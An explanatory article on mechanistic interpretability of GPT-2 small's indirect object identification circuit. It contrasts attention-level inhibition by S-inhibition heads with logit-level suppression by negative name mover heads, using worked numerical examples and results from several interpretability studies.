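# Attention-level inhibition by S-inhibition heads and logit-level suppression in transformers

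## What is the task, and what does it mean for a component to prevent an output?

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is missing its last word, and an English speaker completes it with "Mary". A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, completes it by scoring every word in its vocabulary and favouring the words with the highest scores. Some parts of a transformer copy earlier words of the text into the prediction. "John" also appears earlier in the text, twice, so something has to prevent the model from predicting "John" instead of "Mary".

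The network can prevent the output "John" in two ways. In attention-level inhibition, one part of the network stops a copying part from attending to "John", so it doesn't copy the name. In logit-level suppression, a part subtracts directly from the score of "John", whatever other parts have added to it. Either way, "John" ends up with a low score, so you can't tell from the output alone which one happened. Researchers found parts of both kinds in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by studying this one type of sentence.

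### The task

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* for what was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is one token (the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one), so sentences from the same template line up position by position. The two names open the sentence in either order, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", so a model cannot succeed by always picking the first name or always the second.

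The notation is short:

- IO is the indirect object, "Mary": the name that occurs once, and the right answer.
- S is the subject, "John": the name that occurs twice, and the wrong answer. S1 and S2 are the positions of its first and second mention.
- END is the last position, the final "to", where the model predicts the next word.
- A logit is the score of a candidate next token before the model turns scores into probabilities.
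- The logit difference is the logit of IO minus the logit of S. It is positive when the model ranks the right name above the wrong one.

To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so a logit difference of $d$ between the two names makes IO $e^d$ times as probable as S. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked IO above S in 99.3% of cases and gave IO a probability of 49% on average. Most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

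GPT-2 small performs this task reliably, as do five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8% for these six models. But *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found 225 errors in a test set of 26,000 prompts, a little under 1%.

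The logit difference measures how well the model does the task. A component that raises the logit of "Mary" by one point increases it by the same amount as one that lowers the logit of "John" by one point, so the logit difference alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (He et al.). Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10.

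*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what these heads do. At every token position the network holds a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which starts as a representation of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector is called the residual stream, and it is a running sum of everything the layers have added so far. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until a later component adds its opposite.

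A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, the MLP. The MLP works on one position at a time, and only attention heads carry information between positions. The name "Mary" can therefore get from the start of the sentence to END only through an attention head.

Each head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head attends. From the residual stream at its own position $i$ the head forms a query vector $q_i$, and from each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector $k_j$; the dot product of the two is the attention score. A softmax then turns the scores into weights, by the same exponentiate-and-divide step that turns logits into probabilities. The output-value part, a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole head is

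$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ the weight that the head puts on that position, and $h_i$ the vector that it adds at position $i$. The weights are positive and sum to one.

After the last layer, the unembedding turns the final residual stream vector at END into logits. It holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit is approximately a sum with one term for each component that wrote at END. This is only approximate because a normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding. A head raises the logit of "John" by writing along the unembedding vector of "John" and lowers it by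 writing in the opposite direction.

Earlier heads also affect later ones, because each head reads a stream that earlier heads have added to. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three routes. In query composition, an earlier head's output enters the vector that a later head uses to form its query. In key composition, it enters the later head's keys. Both change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what it moves. Attention-level inhibition in GPT-2 small works through query composition.

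### The heads of the circuit

A circuit, in this field, is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

- Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) copy information about a token to the position just after it.
- Duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) attend from S2 back to S1 and write a signal that the name is a repeat.
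- Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) attend from S2 to the token after S1 and supply much the same signal by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) attend from END to S2 and change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to S.
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) attend from END to a name, mostly IO, and raise that name's logit.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) attend from END to a name and lower that name's logit.
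- Backup name mover heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9) mostly take up the copying when the name mover heads are gone.

Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The negative name movers do not fit this procedure. They lower the logit difference, so on these sentences they subtract more from the logit of "Mary", the right answer, than from that of "John".

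The 26 heads in this account keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when all other heads are disabled. The account covers only attention heads, but the model also needs its MLPs for this task. When Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name. The account also explains the model's successes much better than its failures. When Zhang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the full model's mistakes.

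The 2022 study and its model, which was small even then, are still a standard test case in 2026. *IBCircuit* (2026), which presents an automated method for finding circuits, calls GPT-2 a classical model for such work. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, chose GPT-2 small because the original papers on all of their tasks had used it. This is partly habit, but a better reason is that earlier work had already settled which head has which role in the IOI circuit, and few other behaviours of language models have been mapped this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit for that reason, to test a law about interventions that was first worked out on much larger models.

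### Prevention and double prevention

To prevent an event is to stop it from happening, and double prevention is stopping something that would have prevented an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates double prevention with a catapult. A catch holds the arm of a loaded catapult, preventing the launch. When Pam releases the catch, the rock flies through a window. The force comes entirely from the catapult; Pam only prevents the catch from preventing the launch. Skow's *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (2023) describes the pattern as A preventing B from preventing C from doing something. Philosophers disagree about whether A is a cause of what C does.

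Claiming that a component prevents an output means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In a neural network, researchers can run that alternative using ablation, also called knockout. They replace the component's output with something that carries no information about the prompt, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes.

A claim that a head prevents an output is incomplete without a description of what replaced the head's own output in the ablation, because the results depend a lot on that choice. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They used averages instead, taken over prompts with three different names rather than two. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice,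 which the ablation should remove. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on another prompt, and optimal ablation inserts constants fitted to keep the model's output close to the original. On a scale where 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is an empty circuit's, Zhang and colleagues scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 with averages, 0.906 with optimal constants and 0.644 with resampling.

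Philosophers often draw prevention as an inhibitory link between two neurons, which stops one from firing if the other does. A transformer has no such links. Instead, addition and the softmax each produce a different kind of prevention.

Because the heads' outputs are added together, a head can lower the logit of "John" by writing in the direction opposite to John's unembedding vector. The logit falls by roughly the same amount whatever the other heads have written. But addition alone doesn't let one head stop another from acting, because each head's output is added regardless of the rest. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a precise version of this claim, that a component's effect does not depend on the state of the components around it if everything downstream is affine (made up of fixed linear maps and added constants).

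The softmax breaks that independence. Suppose a name mover head attends only to the two names, John and Mary, and adds four times its attention weight on each name to that name's logit. If both names have the same attention score, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, each name gains 2 points, and the logit difference is zero. If an earlier head then changes the query so that John's attention score falls by 2, the weights become 0.12 for John and 0.88 for Mary. John gains about 0.5 points and Mary about 3.5, so the logit difference is about 3, even though no head has subtracted anything from John's logit.

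A subtracting head could have produced the same difference of 3 by leaving the attention alone and subtracting 3 from John's logit. Removing the name mover head distinguishes the two cases. The change of query then has no effect, because there is no copying to prevent, but the subtracting head still lowers John's logit by 3, as long as it doesn't depend on the name mover.

Papers do not always distinguish attention-level inhibition from logit-level suppression. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses the name "S-Inhibitor" for heads in a deeper model that attend to the subject and lower its logit directly, which makes them a kind of negative name mover in Wang and colleagues' terms. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small as suppressing the subject's logit at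 the final position. That is a fair description of the end result, since John's logit does end up lower than it would have been, but it is wrong about the mechanism.

The made-up case also contains a double prevention. Attention weights sum to one, so more weight on "John" leaves less for "Mary". By lowering John's attention score, the earlier head prevents "John" from reducing Mary's share, and Mary's logit rises from 2 to 3.5 even though that head wrote nothing about "Mary". An earlier head can also raise Mary's logit by drawing a negative name mover's attention away from "Mary", which shrinks the amount subtracted. Unlike the catch on the catapult, these effects are a matter of degree. A softmax never brings a weight down to exactly zero, and a subtraction can be too small to matter, so in a transformer "prevents" always means "lowers by some amount, compared with a stated alternative".

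## How do S-inhibition heads stop the subject from being copied?

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small, called S-inhibition heads, keep the name movers from attending to "John" by changing their queries. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by working backwards from the model's output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths.

### From the repeated name to the last position

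No position can attend to later ones, so the model cannot represent at S1, the first "John", that the name will appear again. It can first detect the repetition at S2, where two groups of heads mark it.

The duplicate token heads detect the repeated subject directly. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1, and Wang and colleagues think the heads copy the position of the earlier mention into the residual stream at S2. On sequences of random tokens, these heads also attend strongly from a repeated token to its earlier copy, so the behaviour doesn't depend on names or grammar.

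The induction heads detect the repeated name indirectly, through the token after its first occurrence. In "When Mary and John went to the store", the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 copy information about "John" one position to the right, onto "went". At S2, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 match the second "John" against that copy and attend to "went". In ordinary text, this mechanism helps continue repeated phrases. After one "John went", an induction head raises the logit of "went" the next time "John" appears. On IOI sentences, the S-inhibition heads use the same output as a signal that "John" is repeated and as a pointer to the name's first position. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the model turns an induction head's output into this pointer.

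The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then move this information from S2 to END. Their average attention from END to S2 is 0.51. Earlier heads influence them mainly through value composition. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also increased the logit difference through the S-inhibition heads' keys, while 0.1 and 3.0 appeared to reduce it. No earlier head had a significant effect through the queries.

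The S-inhibition heads add their output to the residual stream at END, and the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) form their queries from that stream in the next two layers. Wang and colleagues took the part of those queries that came from the four S-inhibition heads and replaced it with its value on prompts with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to S1 and less to "Mary".

Name movers copy the names they attend to almost mechanically. On normal prompts they put an average weight of 0.59 on IO. The more they attend to a name, the further they write along its unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover with perfect attention by passing the vector at a name's position through the head's output-value matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, against less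 than 20% for an average head. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used a stricter criterion, which required the attended token to rank first. Name mover 9.9 scored 100%. The S-inhibition heads scored 0%, so they attend to a name without copying it.

All of Wang and colleagues' measurements here come from the 2022 version of their study, which lists 26 heads in the circuit. Their ICLR 2023 abstract lists 28 heads in the same number of classes.

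### Which part of the attention score changes

Apart from some rescaling and constants, a name mover's query and key are both linear functions of the residual stream, so a single matrix $W_{QK}$ is enough to compute the attention score. Because the residual stream at END is a sum, the score is a sum too:

$$q_{\text{END}} \cdot k_{S} \;=\; x_{\text{END}}^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_{S} \;=\; \underbrace{h_{\text{inh}}^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_{S}}_{\text{S-inhibition heads}} \;+\; \sum_{c} o_{c}^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_{S}.$$

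Here $x_S$ is the residual stream at a mention of "John", $h_{\text{inh}}$ is the combined output of the four S-inhibition heads at END, and each $o_c$ is the output of some other component there. The S-inhibition heads change the first term, and the score at "John" falls if that term is negative. Their output at END doesn't affect $x_S$, so a name mover that attended to "John" anyway would still copy it and raise John's logit.

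The vector $h_{\text{inh}}$ also enters Mary's score, because one query serves every position. A softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the contribution of the S-inhibition heads to the choice between the names is

$$h_{\text{inh}}^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_{IO} - x_{S}).$$

The heads help when this number is positive. They can make it positive with a negative term at S, a positive term at IO, or both.

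The formula also shows why the query is the natural place to intervene. The key at S1 depends only on the text up to S1, so it can't reflect the later repetition at S2. The name movers form their query at END, which comes after S2, so the query can include that information.

### A worked example

We can extend the earlier two-name example to include the other words. For simplicity, we treat both mentions of "John" as one position and all the remaining tokens as another. Suppose a name mover gives a score of 2 to IO, 2 to S and 1 to the rest of the sentence, and adds 10 points to a name's logit per unit of attention. The S-inhibition heads then lower the score at S by 2.

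| | IO | S | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention before | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Points added to the logit before | 4.2 | 4.2 | – |
| Score after | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention after | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Points added to the logit after | 6.7 | 0.9 | – |

John's logit falls by 3.3 points, as intended. Mary's logit rises by 2.4, although Mary's score is still 2 and no head wrote anything new towards "Mary". The logit difference goes from 0 to about 5.8, and about two fifths of that increase comes from the rise in Mary's logit.

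"Mary" doesn't get all the attention that "John" loses. The softmax divides it among the other positions in proportion to the weights they already had, so of the 0.33 that S gives up, 0.24 goes to IO and 0.09 to the rest. In general, if the score at S falls by $\delta$ and the other scores stay put, the new weight on IO is

$$A'_{IO} = \frac{A_{IO}}{1 - A_{S}\,(1 - e^{-\delta})}.$$

An S-inhibition head can only redistribute attention that the name mover would otherwise give to S, which limits the gain. However far the score at S falls, IO's weight can't exceed $0.42/(1-0.42)$, or about 0.73, so Mary's logit can gain at most about 3.1 points this way. The gain also depends on how much attention "John" had to begin with. If the name mover had given S a weight of only 0.05, removing it completely would have raised Mary's weight by about 5%.

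### The token signal and the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could turn the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name, so that the name movers avoid any position that holds "John", or they could pass on the location of S1, so that the name movers avoid that position, whatever name it holds. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. On a normal prompt, both signals point to the same word, so the model's output doesn't show which one it uses.

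They separated the two by making the signals disagree. They ran the model on an altered sentence, recorded the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, inserted these into a run on the original sentence, and let all the later layers compute as usual. Take the original "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and consider what different altered sentences supply:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal, "John", but its position signal points to the first of the two names, where the original has "Mary".
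- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both signals, so that name and location both point to "Mary".
- "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" keeps the position signal, but its token signal is a name that the original doesn't contain.

The token signal can thus be original, random or inverted, and the position signal original or inverted. That makes six datasets, one for each combination. The logit differences were:

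| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (S) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (IO) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before, even though John was still the giver in the prompt. The name movers' attention also moved to S1. So these four heads carry nearly all of the information that decides between the names. When the two signals conflicted, position had more effect than name. With the right position and the wrong name, the model still favoured "Mary" by 1.77, while with the right name and the wrong position it favoured "John" by 0.99.

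Wang and colleagues summarise the table as a sum of two effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted name. The coefficient 2.31 is half the average gap between the columns, and 0.99 is half the average gap between the top and bottom rows. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

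That is a good fit for two numbers, but all six measured values are higher than the formula's, by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the average error from about 0.28 to 0.10. The constant would stand for a small preference for IO that doesn't depend on either signal and perhaps arises outside these four heads.

The table shows effects on the output by every route, since all the later layers ran again with the inserted vectors. Wang and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the later name-copying heads influence one another. The 2.31 and 0.99 therefore include whatever the negative and backup name movers did in response. Separate measurements of attention link the signals to the name movers, because the two signals together accounted for the whole average gap between attention to IO and attention to S1.

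### Where the signals come from, and what they encode

The position signal comes from the heads that mark the repetition at S2. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, most likely from S2 itself, where the residual stream represents "John" from the start.

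It is less clear what the position signal encodes. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer prefixes, which shift every name to the right but leave the distance from S1 to S2 unchanged. The logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't encode S1's absolute position. They expected it to encode mostly the position of S1 relative to S2, such as the number of tokens between them.

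The prefix test doesn't establish that, though, because a longer prefix would also leave a signal for "the first name" or "the second name" unchanged. Within a template, S1's place in the name order and its distance from S2 always change together, because moving S1 from the second name to the first also puts it two tokens further from S2.

Wang and colleagues list other gaps. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, or what the MLPs and normalisation steps contribute. They also did not check the weights to confirm that the duplicate token heads work by detecting identical tokens and copying positions. Later studies have filled some of these gaps by examining the weights and the directions heads use to communicate.

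### The inhibition signal in the weights

If the S-inhibition heads really write to the name movers' queries, their weights should fit together. The output-value matrix of an S-inhibition head should write in directions that the query-key matrix of a name mover reads. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a score for this fit,

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F},$$

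where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. On whole heads of GPT-2 small the score is mostly noise. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Splitting each matrix with the singular value decomposition first gave much clearer results. The decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. In head 8.6, component 8.6.2 fits name mover 9.9 far better than the rest, five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also have one or occasionally two dominant components.

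Merullo and colleagues then tested whether these components matter by editing the weights and measuring head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. This difference averages about 0.7 in the unedited model. Deleting the best-fitting component of one head lowered it by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the deletion made little difference. When they kept only the best-fitting component in each of the four heads and deleted the other 63 in each, the difference was still about 0.3. When they kept only each head's largest component, the one it writes most strongly in general, the difference was 0.04.

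Four components out of 256 thus preserve a little under half of the inhibition, a large share for so few, but the rest depends on the other 252. The token signal may account for some of that remainder, because a single direction can distinguish "first" from "second" but probably could not identify one name among a hundred.

A more direct experiment shows what these components encode. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a fixed vector along the direction that component 8.10.1 writes, and varied its scale. They used 200 prompts, half with IO first and half with S first. Negative scaling made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, whether it was S or IO, and positive scaling made it attend less to the second. The inserted vector didn't come from the prompt, so it had no information about who was in the sentence and acted only as a position signal.

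One fixed vector picked out the first or second name across a set of prompts, which suggests that the signal encodes order rather than distance. This isn't conclusive, because a difference of a few tokens between templates might not matter much to a signal based on rough distance.

Makelov and colleagues had argued that patching a small subspace can change a model's output for misleading reasons. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the inhibition subspaces between nearly identical prompts and compared the results with Makelov's. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for Makelov's baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for this task. The inhibition subspaces, which were taken from the weights, therefore had an effect fairly close to that of the optimised direction.

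However, high scores don't by themselves identify S-inhibition heads. The weights show that two heads can communicate, but finding out what information they pass takes an intervention. The strongest fit with head 9.9 that Merullo and colleagues found outside the known circuit was a component of head 8.3, yet deleting it lowered the inhibition measure by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to direct 9.9 towards words that would make a plausible continuation, such as "pork" after "eating".

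### Which directions the name movers read

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, approached the same connection from the receiving end. They applied the singular value decomposition to the query-key matrix of the head that does the attending, which splits each attention score into 64 terms:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

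A term is large when the query position has a strong component along $u_k$, the key position has a strong component along $v_k$, and the weight $\sigma_k$ isn't small. For a given pair of positions, usually no more than 20 terms, and often just two or three, account for the score, and the others roughly cancel out.

When Franco and Crovella counted everything that earlier heads had written at END, many heads seemed to contribute to the scores of name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known S-inhibition heads didn't stand out. Keeping only the directions that mattered for the score removed most of this noise, and head 8.6 then stood out for both name movers. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 also showed up for 9.9. On the key side, the directions that 9.9 uses cleanly separated names from other words. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the keys mark the candidates and the query selects among them.

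Franco and Crovella checked the connections into 10.0 by intervention. Subtracting the relevant part of an earlier head's output lowered the logit difference, and adding it a second time raised it. The edited residual stream generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original (1 would mean no change of direction), so the logit difference is sensitive to a very small part of what 8.6 writes. The method is less accurate at finding the whole circuit. Even after filtering, only 52% of the heads it picked out were in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and it found 69% of that circuit's heads.

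*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) traces the mechanism back to the repetition of the name. The paper splits each of the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components, trained so that each is active together with a recognisable feature of the residual stream. Duplicate token head 3.0 has a component associated with repeated names and tokens, and induction head 5.5 has one associated with induction. Both are among the strongest inputs to two components of the value matrix of head 8.6. Those two components are active on names and pronouns, and respond more to repeated ones. The output of 8.6 feeds the queries of both the name movers and the negative name movers.

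Cao and colleagues also partly explain why 8.6 attends to S2. One component of the head's key matrix takes input from the same two components of 3.0 and 5.5. When they deleted it and its partner in the query matrix from the weights, most of the attention to S2 disappeared. This suggests that the mark of repetition both attracts the head's attention to S2 and supplies part of what the head moves from there. The result is in slight tension with Wang and colleagues' finding that 3.0 works against the task through the S-inhibition heads' keys, but the two may be compatible because that finding covered all four heads at once and everything 3.0 writes. The deletion tests only where 8.6 attends, not its connection to the name movers.

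### Pushing "John" down or pulling "Mary" up

Wang and colleagues measured attention weights, which can't show whether S-inhibition heads lower the score at S, as their name suggests, or raise the score at IO. In the worked example, raising Mary's score from 2 to 4 and leaving John's alone would give weights of 0.84 for IO, 0.11 for S and 0.04 for the rest. "John" would still lose most of its attention, and the ratio between the two names' weights would be the same as when John's score is lowered.

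*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found signs that GPT-2 small does some of this. Its method traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head that attends somewhere, the method removes contributions from earlier components, one direction at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the links of the circuit. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two clean groups according to whether IO or S came first in the sentence, and the wording of the template hardly mattered.

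Much of the difference was in the input to name mover 9.9. One of Franco and colleagues' prompts with S first is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that they describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This match is a positive term at IO, and "Jack" loses attention mainly because "Kelly" gains it, though Franco and colleagues describe the effect as suppression of "Jack". When IO comes first, it can't be the second item, and 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel or repeated structure.

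The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. A language model wrote them after looking at text where each signal was strong, a language model was also used to judge them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the statistical test for having a meaningful description. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The descriptions don't affect the grouping of the circuits or the finding that the combined signal into 9.9's query points in roughly opposite directions for the two orders (the cosine similarity is negative).

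Franco and colleagues take this as evidence for two mechanisms. The opposite directions would also fit a simpler explanation, that a single position signal changes sign with the order of the names, as the component of head 8.10 did when Merullo and colleagues scaled it up and down. In either case, the S-inhibition heads affect which name the query matches, and because of the softmax, a higher score for "Mary" reduces the attention to "John".

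## How do other heads subtract a name from the output directly?

The S-inhibition heads lower John's logit by changing where the name movers attend, while the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, act on the logits directly.

### Copying with the sign reversed

Attention weights are never negative, so when a head attends to a name $N$, the sign of $u_N^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$ determines whether the head raises or lowers that name's logit. Here $u_N$ is the name's unembedding vector and $x_j$ is the residual stream at the name's position. The product is positive in a name mover and negative in a negative name mover.

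Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating their copying test with the sign of the output-value matrix flipped, so that a name passes if it is one of the five tokens whose logits the original matrix lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

Name movers and negative name movers both attend strongly to "Mary", so attention patterns alone can't distinguish them. Only their output-value matrices show whether they raise or lower Mary's logit.

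### They lower the right answer

On IOI sentences, heads 10.7 and 11.10 mostly lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. The logit difference rose sharply. It would have fallen if the heads had mainly been lowering "John". Removing both heads from the 26-head circuit also raised the circuit's logit difference, from about 3.10 to 4.07. The full model still gets the answer right because the heads don't subtract enough to change its top prediction.

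Head 10.7 works against the task, but the GPT-5 answer in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that misdescribes the S-inhibition heads also calls 10.7 a "subject suppressor", which would help with the task. This mistake is easy to make because the task requires the model to keep "John" out of the output, and heads like 10.7 keep names out.

One head in the circuit, 9.7, seems to subtract from "John". Wang and colleagues report that it attends to S2 and writes negatively, but they list it as a backup name mover. They used that class for heads that contributed enough to the logit difference once the name movers were removed and didn't already belong to another class. Head 9.7 qualified because lowering the logit for "John" raises the logit difference, just as copying "Mary" does.

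Head 9.7 contributes little. Removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.95 to 0.81 in a circuit that already lacked the three name movers and five of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues did not study the head closely, so there is little evidence for logit-level suppression of the subject in GPT-2 small.

### A worked subtraction

In the earlier worked example, the name mover attended equally to both names before any inhibition and added 4.2 points to each logit. Suppose a second head attends to S with a weight of 0.6 and writes −8 points per unit of attention to the logit of the name it attends to. It adds $0.6 \times (-8) = -4.8$ points to John's logit and does not change Mary's.

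| | IO | S | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover alone | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| With attention-level inhibition | 6.7 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| With the subtracting head | 4.2 | −0.6 | 4.8 |

Both methods make "Mary" the top prediction, but only attention-level inhibition makes it more probable relative to unrelated words. It raises Mary's logit by 2.4, which multiplies the ratio of Mary's probability to that of a word such as "the" by about 11. Subtraction leaves that ratio unchanged. It lowers the probability of "John", so the probabilities of all the other words, including "Mary", rise in proportion.

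Subtraction can also lower a logit further than attention-level inhibition can. Inhibition can at most remove the 4.2 points that the name mover would have added to "John", which brings the contribution to zero, while the subtracting head brought it to −0.6.

The real negative name movers subtract the other name, IO, in the same way. Suppose the S-inhibition heads have already acted, leaving logits of 6.7 for IO ("Mary") and 0.9 for S, and the subtracting head attends to IO with a weight of 0.3. Mary's logit falls by 2.4 points to 4.3, and the logit difference shrinks from 5.8 to 3.4. "Mary" still has the higher logit, but the subtraction has cancelled all that it gained from the inhibition.

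These sums are only approximate in a real model because of layer normalisation. Leaving aside a learned rescaling, the model subtracts the mean from the final residual stream and divides it by a measure of its size, $s$, before the unembedding. The logit of a token $t$ is then

$$\ell_t = \frac{u_t \cdot x_{\text{END}}}{s}.$$

A head that writes a large vector changes $s$ as well as $x_{\text{END}}$, so it rescales what every other component contributed. If the subtracting head made $s$ 5% larger, Mary's 4.2 points would shrink to 4.0, even though the head wrote nothing about "Mary". Wang and colleagues left this scaling out when they compared attention with what each head writes. They had tried approximating it, but the methods were complicated and gave similar results.

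### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 lowers the right answer on IOI sentences, but these are a tiny part of the text that GPT-2 small learned from. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the model's training data, and found that its main role is to correct other parts of the model when they copy too readily.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

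1. Earlier components predict a word that already occurs in the text. Here they predict "love", which would give "All's fair in love and love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love", because the model is currently predicting that word.
3. The head writes against the unembedding vector of "love". The logit of "love" falls, and "war" gains probability.

The same thing happens in ordinary prose. In a passage about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", earlier parts of the model predict another "Adobe", but head 10.7 lowers that prediction. The actual next word is "passwords".

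On an IOI sentence, the name movers copy "Mary" into the residual stream at END, and head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head does this whether the copied word is right or wrong. The copied name is nearly always right on these sentences, so lowering its logit makes the model's prediction worse.

To see how often the head works this way, McDougall and colleagues replaced its output with an average and looked for the places where the model's predictions got worse. They sampled from the 5% of cases in which the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the context met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head, it was one of the two words the head attended to most, and it was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.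 About 80% of the sampled cases qualified.

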